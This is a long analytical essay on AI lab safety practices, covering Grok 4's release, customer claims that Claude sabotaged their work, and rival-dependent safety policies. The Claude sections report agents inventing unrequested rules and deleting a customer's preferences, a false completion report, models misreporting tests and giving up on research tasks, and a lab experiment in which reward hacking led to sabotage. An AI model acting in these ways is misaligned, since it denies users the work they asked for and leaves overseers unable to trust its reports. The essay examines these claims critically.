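In early July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the chatbot offline and soon after launched a more capable model, Grok 4. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations then publicly criticised the company's safety culture. xAI had not published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, dangers and safety tests.

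Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* reports that Barak had hesitated to post because he worked at a competitor, but said "it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless". Both men posted under their own names, and neither employer appears to have made a formal complaint.

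It was easy to check whether xAI had published a model card for Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found none, and xAI did not answer her questions about whether one existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed commitments to disclose its models' abilities and be open about its risk assessments. Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI confirmed something close to this, saying that when users asked for the model's opinion, it looked up what Musk or the company had said.

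Marks wrote that one could only wonder which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Others claimed that the company had done no safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied this and said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. His reply did not resolve Marks's complaint, because outsiders still could not judge the tests.

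Barak's criticism was a little awkward because OpenAI, like Google, had released models before publishing the accompanying cards. But xAI had still published less than either company.

xAI responded first by changing the instructions it gives Grok and posting the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This addressed the searches for Musk's views but not the question about dangerous abilities. In August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 that included results from biological, chemical and cyber tests. The card gives Hendrycks's account some support, but it could not help anyone judge the model before its release. It is also unclear whether the criticism had prompted xAI to publish it.

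No independent assessment was available to settle the argument at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded leading developers on safety, but its reviewers finished scoring before Grok 4 came out. Much later, two former employees told The Verge that safety standards at xAI were weak, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever", according to The Decoder. Their accounts fit the critics' suspicions, but both employees were anonymous, and their accounts don't show which tests xAI ran on Grok 4.

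Barak and Marks were asking xAI for a document it could easily provide. If xAI had done careful tests, publishing the results would have answered the criticism. The accusations against Claude were harder to answer, because Anthropic would have had to prove that its models were not doing what was alleged.

### The November claims about Claude

On 24 November 2026, the start-up founder Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for research. The post got nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had built a tool called "DoNotSabotage" that sent research tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon instead of Claude. He also had a contract with Anthropic, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*.

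Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse, who makes the Retro Diffusion image models, published pictures from two pixel-art models that looked like direct evidence. The model Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed his training runs and given the model too few high-resolution examples, though its tests had passed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the fullest account of his claims and those that followed.

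The accusers were all customers. Some, like Astropulse, also develop AI models or tools, but Astropulse's pixel-art models hardly compete with Claude. No large rival appears to have joined the accusers. Google's and OpenAI's models were involved because customers chose to use them, and there is no public sign that either company ran an audit, endorsed the claims or changed its dealings with Anthropic.

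Astropulse's comparison is weaker than it looks because two models can be at very different stages after the same number of training steps. A training step is one update to a model's internal settings, and how much the model learns from it depends on its design, its data and how many examples it sees at once. Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, objected that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon may have begun with working code and a record of what had gone wrong. Arbus asked for the session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate, and Astropulse replied that he was gathering the material. As of early December, neither appears to have published a result.

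Even a fair comparison would have needed more than one attempt with each model. AI coding agents make different choices each time, and one bad choice early in a long project can ruin everything built on it.

Complaints about Claude had rested on a poor comparison before. In spring 2026, the testing platform BridgeBench reported that the model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* explains that the researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the two runs used different sets of tasks and that scores on comparable tasks had changed only modestly. But users' complaints had some basis. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic had changed the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, though the company denied doing so to save computing power.

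### Keeper's logs

Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper, published better evidence for his accusations against Claude. He said it had secretly added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. He then posted a timeline drawn from Claude's work logs, internal messages and code history, with four redacted exhibits.

According to Keeper, its machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Another helper soon added skin tone. On 22 October, Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, Claude's review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway.

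A month later, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven members it had sampled had no usable looks preferences left. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

If the logs are complete, Claude broke an instruction and gave the lead false information, but the reason is much less clear. The code threw out a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the eye-color preference too. It also threw out preferences about freckles, which Keeper's model didn't track. A model carrying out a plan against skin-tone matching would have had no reason to remove those. A badly written filter seems more likely, although the decision to treat skin tone as protected may well have come from values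 that Claude learned in training.

Claude had also partly disclosed the change. Crémieux, one of two people whom Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences". A summary sent with the code for review also mentioned it in one line. Kozloski replied that nobody had asked for the rule and that only an automated reviewer had read all the code, because Keeper was shipping about a million lines a week. The disclosure makes "silently" an exaggeration, but a customer who has told a model to keep something should not have to learn of its deletion from a one-line note.

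Kozloski said he was still gathering the logs on the IQ model, so that accusation had much less public support.

### Neon's audits and Claude's apologies

Several accusers had used Google's Neon to look for faults in code that Claude had written. Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. A developer called Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classed 142 of 413 Opus changes as "security theater". According to Astropulse's audit, Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched".

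With these prompts, the accusers told Neon what to find. Almost any large program contains slow code, needless checks and odd decisions, and a model told to look for sabotage may describe these as sabotage. The accusers could have tested for this by giving Neon the same prompts with code written by people, or by Neon itself, without saying who wrote it. If Neon had reported sabotage there at a similar rate, its findings would have been weak evidence against Claude. None of the accusers appears to have published such a test.

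The mobile-game developer Youssof Al Toukhi blamed Claude for 58 unwanted policies in his game, one of which had broken advertising tracking for 60% of his test players. His own audit traced about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to default settings for features nobody had built yet. If those figures are right, nearly a third of the supposed sabotage was not Claude's work.

There is no evidence that Google designed Neon to criticise Anthropic's models, though Google would gain customers if people came to distrust Claude. A more ordinary concern is that Neon may flag code as faulty only because it differs from what Neon would have written. METR's AI assistants had the opposite bias in the Hugging Face investigation, tending to favour the agents under review. An AI reviewer can therefore be too lenient or too harsh, so users need to measure its errors before relying on its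 findings.

People can still use Neon's audits to decide what to check. Keeper's engineers could confirm the deleted preferences in the code history without trusting Neon. Astropulse said that removing Claude's changes made his software run 1.6 times faster. Anyone with both versions could measure this, but a speed gain shows only that the earlier code was inefficient.

Other users treated Claude's apology as a confession. When one asked about the Keeper story, Claude answered, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", but added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Schirano complained that Claude admitted to "a mistake" but would not explain it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, answered that questioning a model about its behaviour proves nothing, because chatbots almost always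 apologise, even when they made the right choice. A model asked about the Keeper story also has no memory of what the agents in Keeper's system were doing, so it is judging the account it was given.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it relied on Claude's stated beliefs to explain its own break-ins.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

The accusation spread partly because Anthropic had once limited Claude's answers without telling users. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card that new measures would make the model less effective at "frontier LLM development". The measures covered work on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind Claude, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on, according to an excerpt in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

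According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic could weaken the model's answers without warning the user by altering the prompt before the model received it, using "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity, or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected these hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable's cyber and biology safeguards, by contrast, openly passed blocked requests to another model.

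Anthropic was itself responding to a worry about rivals. Its revised *System Card* (2026) says that the company did not want to speed up other developers' work on dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic acted unilaterally on a general suspicion, without naming a rival or pointing to a particular failure. The response also had a commercial side, because Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson cited national security too, saying that foreign adversaries might use Claude to get more out of their own chips.

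Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs used safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Will Brown, of the start-up Prime Intellect, worried that outside evaluators could have gotten wrong results if Anthropic had secretly weakened the model they were using.

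Brown's worry matters for independent review because, if a developer can weaken a model without saying so, evaluators can't be sure their results apply to the model other people get.

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. Blocked requests now go to an Opus model with a notice. The company revised the card on 11 June, the day before the government order that took Fable 5 offline. Freedom Bunker found the original card still on Anthropic's site in November with no note of the change, which helps explain why people were sharing it as proof of current policy.

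The June limits cannot explain most of the later complaints. Arbus said the limits lasted two days and applied only to Fable 5. Keeper's deleted preferences date from October, and the change that removed them lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author. Matchmaking is also not frontier AI development. Still, after the June episode, Anthropic's denial in November deserved less automatic trust than it would have in May.

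### Over-caution and the newer research limits

Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He called the behaviour "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. According to Soha, Arbus added that the problem was not specific to machine-learning research and that Anthropic also saw it in its internal work.

Over-caution fits much of the evidence. At Keeper, one agent invented a rule about protected traits and others followed it, including one that adopted it for a new task a month later. Al Toukhi said Claude had treated a non-binding draft consultation paper as law. Wappy found that Claude had set limits that later sessions treated as fixed. Over-caution explains Astropulse's slow and faulty training runs less well, and it doesn't excuse the false message to Keeper's lead.

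Anthropic published no figures for how often this happens in its own work, but its June system card lists cases in which Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, misreported what it had done. In one, Claude said it had tested work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review. If these cases come from Anthropic's own projects, as seems likely, Claude can mislead people about its work even when its developer has every reason to want that work to succeed.

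Arbus's denial also does not rule out sabotage, because a model can learn to sabotage without anyone training it to. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model later sabotaged safety-research code in 12% of trials. The researchers had chosen those conditions to provoke bad behaviour, and ordinary Claude models did not sabotage code in the same tests. The experiment shows that unintended sabotage is possible, but it is not evidence that it happened to Keeper or Astropulse.

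Anthropic has also openly limited a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. It acknowledged using training to reduce some abilities that could speed up AI development, but says ordinary programming is unaffected, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that the system card also shows that Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable 5.2's underlying model, gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests.

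A researcher who hit one of these limits might well suspect sabotage, though a model that stops before running anything leaves an obvious gap. Astropulse instead complained of code that passed its tests and then trained badly. The new limits also cannot explain what happened at Keeper in October, because Fable 5.2 came out in November. They could have affected Astropulse if he was using that model and his work came close enough to what Anthropic had restricted.

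### A test that could separate sabotage from error

Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that favours faster technological progress, asked Anthropic for outside benchmarks or audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. A useful test would compare Claude with other models on AI research tasks and on similarly difficult tasks in another technical field. If Claude sabotages AI research, the gap between its results in the two fields should be larger than other models' gaps, with worse results on the AI tasks. If it is careless or over-cautious, it should make similar mistakes in both fields.

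Suppose, to take invented numbers, that Claude completes 80% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the AI tasks, while a comparison model completes 80% and 75%. The AI tasks are a little harder for both models, but Claude's drop is 15 points larger:

(80 − 60) − (80 − 75) = 15

The standard error of that figure would be about 19 points with 20 independent runs in each of the four groups, so chance could easily produce the figure. With 400 runs in each group, it would be about 4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Astropulse's comparison had one project on each side.

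Every run should start from the same clean code, with the same instructions, tools, computing power and time. Testers should include Neon or Astra, as well as Opus 5.5, which Arbus says did not get the training that limited Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 did worse than Opus 5.5 only on AI research, the disclosed limits would be the obvious explanation. If Opus 5.5 also underperformed only on AI research, that would be harder for Anthropic to explain.

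A low score would still not establish sabotage, since a model can fail at a task without hiding it. Reviewers would also have to compare Claude's work with its own account of that work. The worrying result would be a pattern, concentrated in AI research, of Claude describing code with hidden faults as working. This pattern would justify searching Anthropic's training records, though it would not show whether the company intended it.

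The reviewers should not know which model wrote the code. Testers would have to remove names, comments and co-author labels, and mix in human-written code and some planted faults. This would show how often reviewers miss real problems and how often they mistake ordinary errors for sabotage. If testers used Neon as a reviewer, they could give it both a neutral prompt and an accusing one and measure how much its answers changed.

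Claude might also behave better if it suspected it was being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers could make such suspicion less likely by using copies of real projects, with their owners' permission, and by describing the same job as AI research in some runs and as something else in others.

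An outside test could miss a hidden safeguard like the one in June, which Anthropic estimated would affect very few requests. Someone with access to Anthropic's systems would have to check whether the company was altering prompts or steering the model. The METR team that Anthropic has given employee-like access might be able to check, though nobody appears to have asked it to. Astropulse could run a small version of the test himself by giving Claude and Neon the same clean starting code several times and asking someone else to judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

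## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A developer that thinks a rival's safeguards are too weak can also respond by loosening its own. OpenAI has allowed itself to do this since April 2025, under published conditions. Anthropic took a related step in February 2026 by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. Both companies relied on an argument about marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what other models already pose. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at one company may annoy its customers without stopping the attack.

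Under these policies, a developer that wrongly decides its rival is careless may become less careful itself, exposing the public to more risk. False alarms about a rival usually lead instead to too much caution, such as an unnecessary shutdown or delay.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines two levels for each. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat. A High model must have strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

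The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of ability. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

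In the post introducing the framework, OpenAI said the clause applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system. The framework also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. Outsiders can hardly examine an unreleased system, so OpenAI would probably need an admission from the rival or a leak to confirm anything about it.

OpenAI's danger levels do not depend on rivals in the same way. It measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a model still counts as High even if several competitors sell something similar. A rival's carelessness can change only the safeguards OpenAI requires, and OpenAI would still have to admit that its model was dangerous.

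Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticeable way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, using any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI's promise of a public announcement doesn't cover this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could make an ordinary release decision a little more lenient without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. The framework doesn't specify how much weight the group may give to baseline risk before OpenAI has to announce an adjustment.

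Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. It still appears to be in force. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which Astra now had. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new framework, and none appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI could change or drop the clause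 when it finishes the rewrite.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set required protections for each level of dangerous ability. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In the 2024 version, the company repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old rules were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level.

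Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the removal on the grounds that the total danger from AI depends on several developers. Anthropic argued that if one of them paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

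Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still includes that sentence. By its own account, the company gave up the pledge because of something it expected rivals to do. OpenAI's clause at least requires OpenAI to confirm a particular failure before it lowers its own requirements.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two sets of measures, those it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding. For example, developers of the most advanced models should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard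 if its rivals do not.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, which seems to be the latest, still contains two promises to delay development or release until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which are those that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that any model has reached this level.

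The promises do not cover the situation that first worried Anthropic, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The second promise depends on all competitors, so it does not apply if even one is careless. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. If a company that secretive built a highly capable model, Anthropic might lack the evidence that would oblige it to wait, even if OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards.

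After readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification on this subject, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. That is much weaker than a promise to pause, but Anthropic has held models back without such a promise. In a reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei said the company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 and kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months because of the delay. Anthropic later postponed initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

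These decisions are evidence that Anthropic still accepts some commercial cost for safety. They don't replace the pledge, because the company could decide differently next time without breaking a rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the rewrite as a question of trust. He noted that Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change within Anthropic, considered the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

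### Who judges the rival

The policies also allow Anthropic to make a marginal-risk argument for going ahead with a model. The company must then explain in a Risk Report, a regular public account of its models' dangers, how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

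| | OpenAI: lowering its safeguards | Anthropic: promises to delay | Anthropic: marginal-risk argument for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic clearly leads, or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by comparison with rivals |
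| Who judges the rival? | OpenAI. Its safety group would normally advise, its leaders decide and a board committee oversees them | Anthropic, using its "best judgment" where information is missing | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The board and the trust must also approve if the argument plays a major role |
| What evidence does it need? | "Rigorous" confirmation, which the framework does not define | "Clear" evidence of a lead, or "strong" evidence about competitors | What Anthropic knows about competitors' models and safeguards |
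| Does anyone outside review it? | Only if OpenAI chooses | No review specific to this judgement | Only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks |

If OpenAI can't tell whether a rival's safeguards are adequate, it can't use its clause and has to keep its own safeguards in place. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors, however, doesn't apply in that situation, so a rival that hides its safety work may free Anthropic from a duty to wait.

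Anthropic has stronger rules on outside review than OpenAI. Its reviewers can have no financial interest in the company, they see the report with almost no redactions, and they can publish their disagreements. But they cannot block the decision, and the company could make it before they finish, because they have 30 days to comment and may receive the report up to a week after the board does. OpenAI may ask independent experts for an opinion, but its framework does not require it to ask anyone whether it has judged a rival correctly.

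Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven reviewers who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute judged Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, to be among the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause near certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts". Their grades are partly a matter of opinion, since the institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI and several of them share its worries, but Anthropic's change is clear from its own policy. The reviewers' finding does not establish whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has a clause that depends on what rivals do.

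### Whether anyone has used the clauses

OpenAI does not appear to have announced lowering its safeguards because of a rival. It promised to make any such change public, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it has not formally used the clause. The silence is weaker evidence that its safety group has not taken baseline risk into account, since the group can do that without an announcement. Anthropic also does not appear to have publicly relied on a marginal-risk argument that needed its board's approval. Its July statement that the feared situation had not arisen suggests that it had seen no need to.

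In 2026 OpenAI mostly tightened its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common safety standards. OpenAI said it had chosen to pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

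That admission makes OpenAI's clause hard to use, because OpenAI would have to confirm what it said it did not know before it could properly lower its safeguards. It has proposed comparing progress partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are difficult to compare between labs, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. Even a reliable figure would not show whether a rival had good safeguards, because perplexity measures ability.

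### The case for depending on rivals

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when a rival has released a dangerous model for anyone to download, because nobody can withdraw the copies and users can remove many of the protections. If that model gives an attacker everything a more restricted model would, keeping the restrictions mainly hurts legitimate users. Anthropic made a similar argument about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, saying that weaker models could produce the same results.

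Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Amodei said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors promote their models as more permissive. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway. A company under that pressure could lose customers to less careful rivals until its safeguards protected very few people, which is the outcome Anthropic described when it dropped the pledge.

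There is also an argument for writing the conditions down, since a company that expects to compromise under pressure can explain in advance when it would do so instead of pretending otherwise. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to its stated conditions, and without them it could weaken a safeguard and call the change routine.

A policy that depends on rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor that finds a much better safeguard, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Amodei calls his broader strategy a "race to the top" and argues that it works far better for a company at the frontier. Anthropic's promise doesn't require it to delay a model while it catches up, so the effect would depend on how hard the company tried.

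### The case against

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own systems. If a rival lets its agents attack outside companies, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a second lab's runaway agents would still do additional damage, because no attacker is choosing between the two. OpenAI's framework covers safeguards against both misaligned models and malicious users, but the clause does not distinguish between them. OpenAI could reasonably answer that its condition about overall risk would rule out loosening protections against its own agents, but the clause would be better if it excluded those protections explicitly.

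Even for misuse, two unprotected models are usually more dangerous than one. If the rival bans an attacker's account, runs out of computing power or repairs its safeguards, an attacker who can switch to another company's unprotected model loses little. A developer should therefore ask how much the rival's model would help an attacker over the next year or so, not just whether it can answer a dangerous question today.

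A more general objection is that if two companies each promise to be careful only while the other is careful, both can keep their promises while being careless. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) draws on a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called the "race to the bottom" on safety a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. Anthropic used the same idea to justify dropping its pledge. But some company has to go first, and Anthropic's old pledge was a way of doing that, although the company had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

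Anthropic replies that going first achieves little if nobody follows, and that a company that stops may lose its influence. The argument is serious, but it depends on a prediction about rivals that Anthropic had not yet seen come true. A better time to abandon the pledge would have been after a competitor went ahead with a dangerous model and weak protections. The warning in its old policy would have let Anthropic keep the pledge until then, and it could have asked an outside body to confirm the competitor's failure before dropping it.

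### How one mistake can lower two companies' safeguards

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that companies A and B each let through 10% of dangerous requests. Attackers try both companies, and any request that gets past the stricter one would also get past the looser one. The share of requests that succeed somewhere is then the larger of the two companies' figures:

success rate = max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the percentages that A and B let through, so the success rate starts at 10%.

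A's researchers find a jailbreak in B's model and estimate that 30% of attempts to misuse the model succeed. The true figure is lower, because B has monitoring that A's researchers can't see, and it stops most misuse. A's safety policy has a clause like OpenAI's. A reasons that because attackers already succeed 30% of the time with B's model, it can let through 25% of attempts without adding to the overall risk and still be stricter than B. A announces the change and shares its figures. If its estimate were right, A would have met every condition of the clause.

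In fact, the success rate has risen from 10% to 25%. B then tests A's model and correctly measures the 25% rate. If B has the same clause, it can loosen its safeguards until 20% of attempts succeed, stay stricter than A, and correctly claim that it has not raised the success rate.

| Stage | A lets through | B lets through | Attackers succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A misjudges B and loosens | 25% | 10% | 25% |
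| B responds to A | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| A finds its mistake and tightens again | 10% | 20% | 20% |

When A corrects its mistake, attackers still succeed twice as often as they did at the start because of B's change, which had looked harmless because A was already looser. In practice, B's change would probably have done harm sooner, since some attackers would have tried only B.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival could fix this. Once A tightens its safeguards, B's are weaker, so a strict reading of the condition would require B to tighten too. But the framework sets no date for rechecking the rival and does not explicitly require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards. A may also never discover its mistake. If it tested B again after B had responded, it would find that B's safeguards really had weakened, and could take this as proof that it had been right from the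 start.

B has the best chance of stopping the decline before A changes anything, because B's monitoring records would correct A's estimate. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, but not to show the rival its evidence first or wait for a reply. If A gave B a few weeks' notice and let an outside tester compare the two companies' figures, A would risk only a short delay in loosening its own safeguards.

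## Acting before a ruling in other fields

AI developers have few settled rules about how much notice to give a rival or when to call off a response, but people in other fields have worked on these problems for decades. Google publishes flaws in its competitors' software on a fixed timetable, and in 2017 its Chrome browser team decided to stop trusting a large security company's certificates. Governments retaliate against one another, or stop imports, before any tribunal has heard the dispute. In each case those involved wrote down their rules and reasons, and enough time has passed to see how their decisions turned out.

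### Project Zero's deadline

Project Zero is a team of Google researchers who look for security flaws in widely used software. When they find one, they send a detailed technical description to the company responsible for the software and tell it when they will publish. The company normally has 90 days to get a fix to users, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

For over a decade before that, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed. Delay matters because attackers often find or buy the same flaws that researchers report. Project Zero can't know for sure whether this has happened in a particular case, so it sets the same deadline for everyone.

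A fixed deadline also reduces suspicion about motives. Google competes with Microsoft and Apple, so if its researchers decided case by case how long to give each company, every short deadline would look like an attack on a competitor.

### The dispute with Microsoft

In October 2014, Google's Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let an ordinary user gain full control of a computer. SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw* describes what followed. In November, Microsoft said it planned a fix for February and asked for more time. Google refused to move its deadline of 11 January 2015, saying it was "fixed for all vendors and bug classes". Microsoft then brought the fix forward to 13 January, its regular monthly update day, but Google would not wait the extra two days. The details became public automatically at the deadline,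 along with code demonstrating the attack.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response team, replied in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that most customers can't protect themselves until the vendor sends an update, so early publication mainly informs attackers. According to Betz, attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix was out, but exploited flaws that became public first far more often. He also thought it wrong for a company's researchers to set deadlines for competitors. But Microsoft's own policy let it publish a warning before a fix if the details were already public, if attacks had begun or if the vendor did not respond.

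Publishing two days before the fix probably did little damage. Microsoft (2015) noted that an attacker needed a valid login and had to run a program on the machine. But publishing on 11 January did not bring users a fix any sooner, since Microsoft had already scheduled it. Google did gain a reputation for keeping to its deadlines, which might speed up later fixes. Its first refusal to extend the deadline may even have sped up this one, because Microsoft then moved the release a month earlier.

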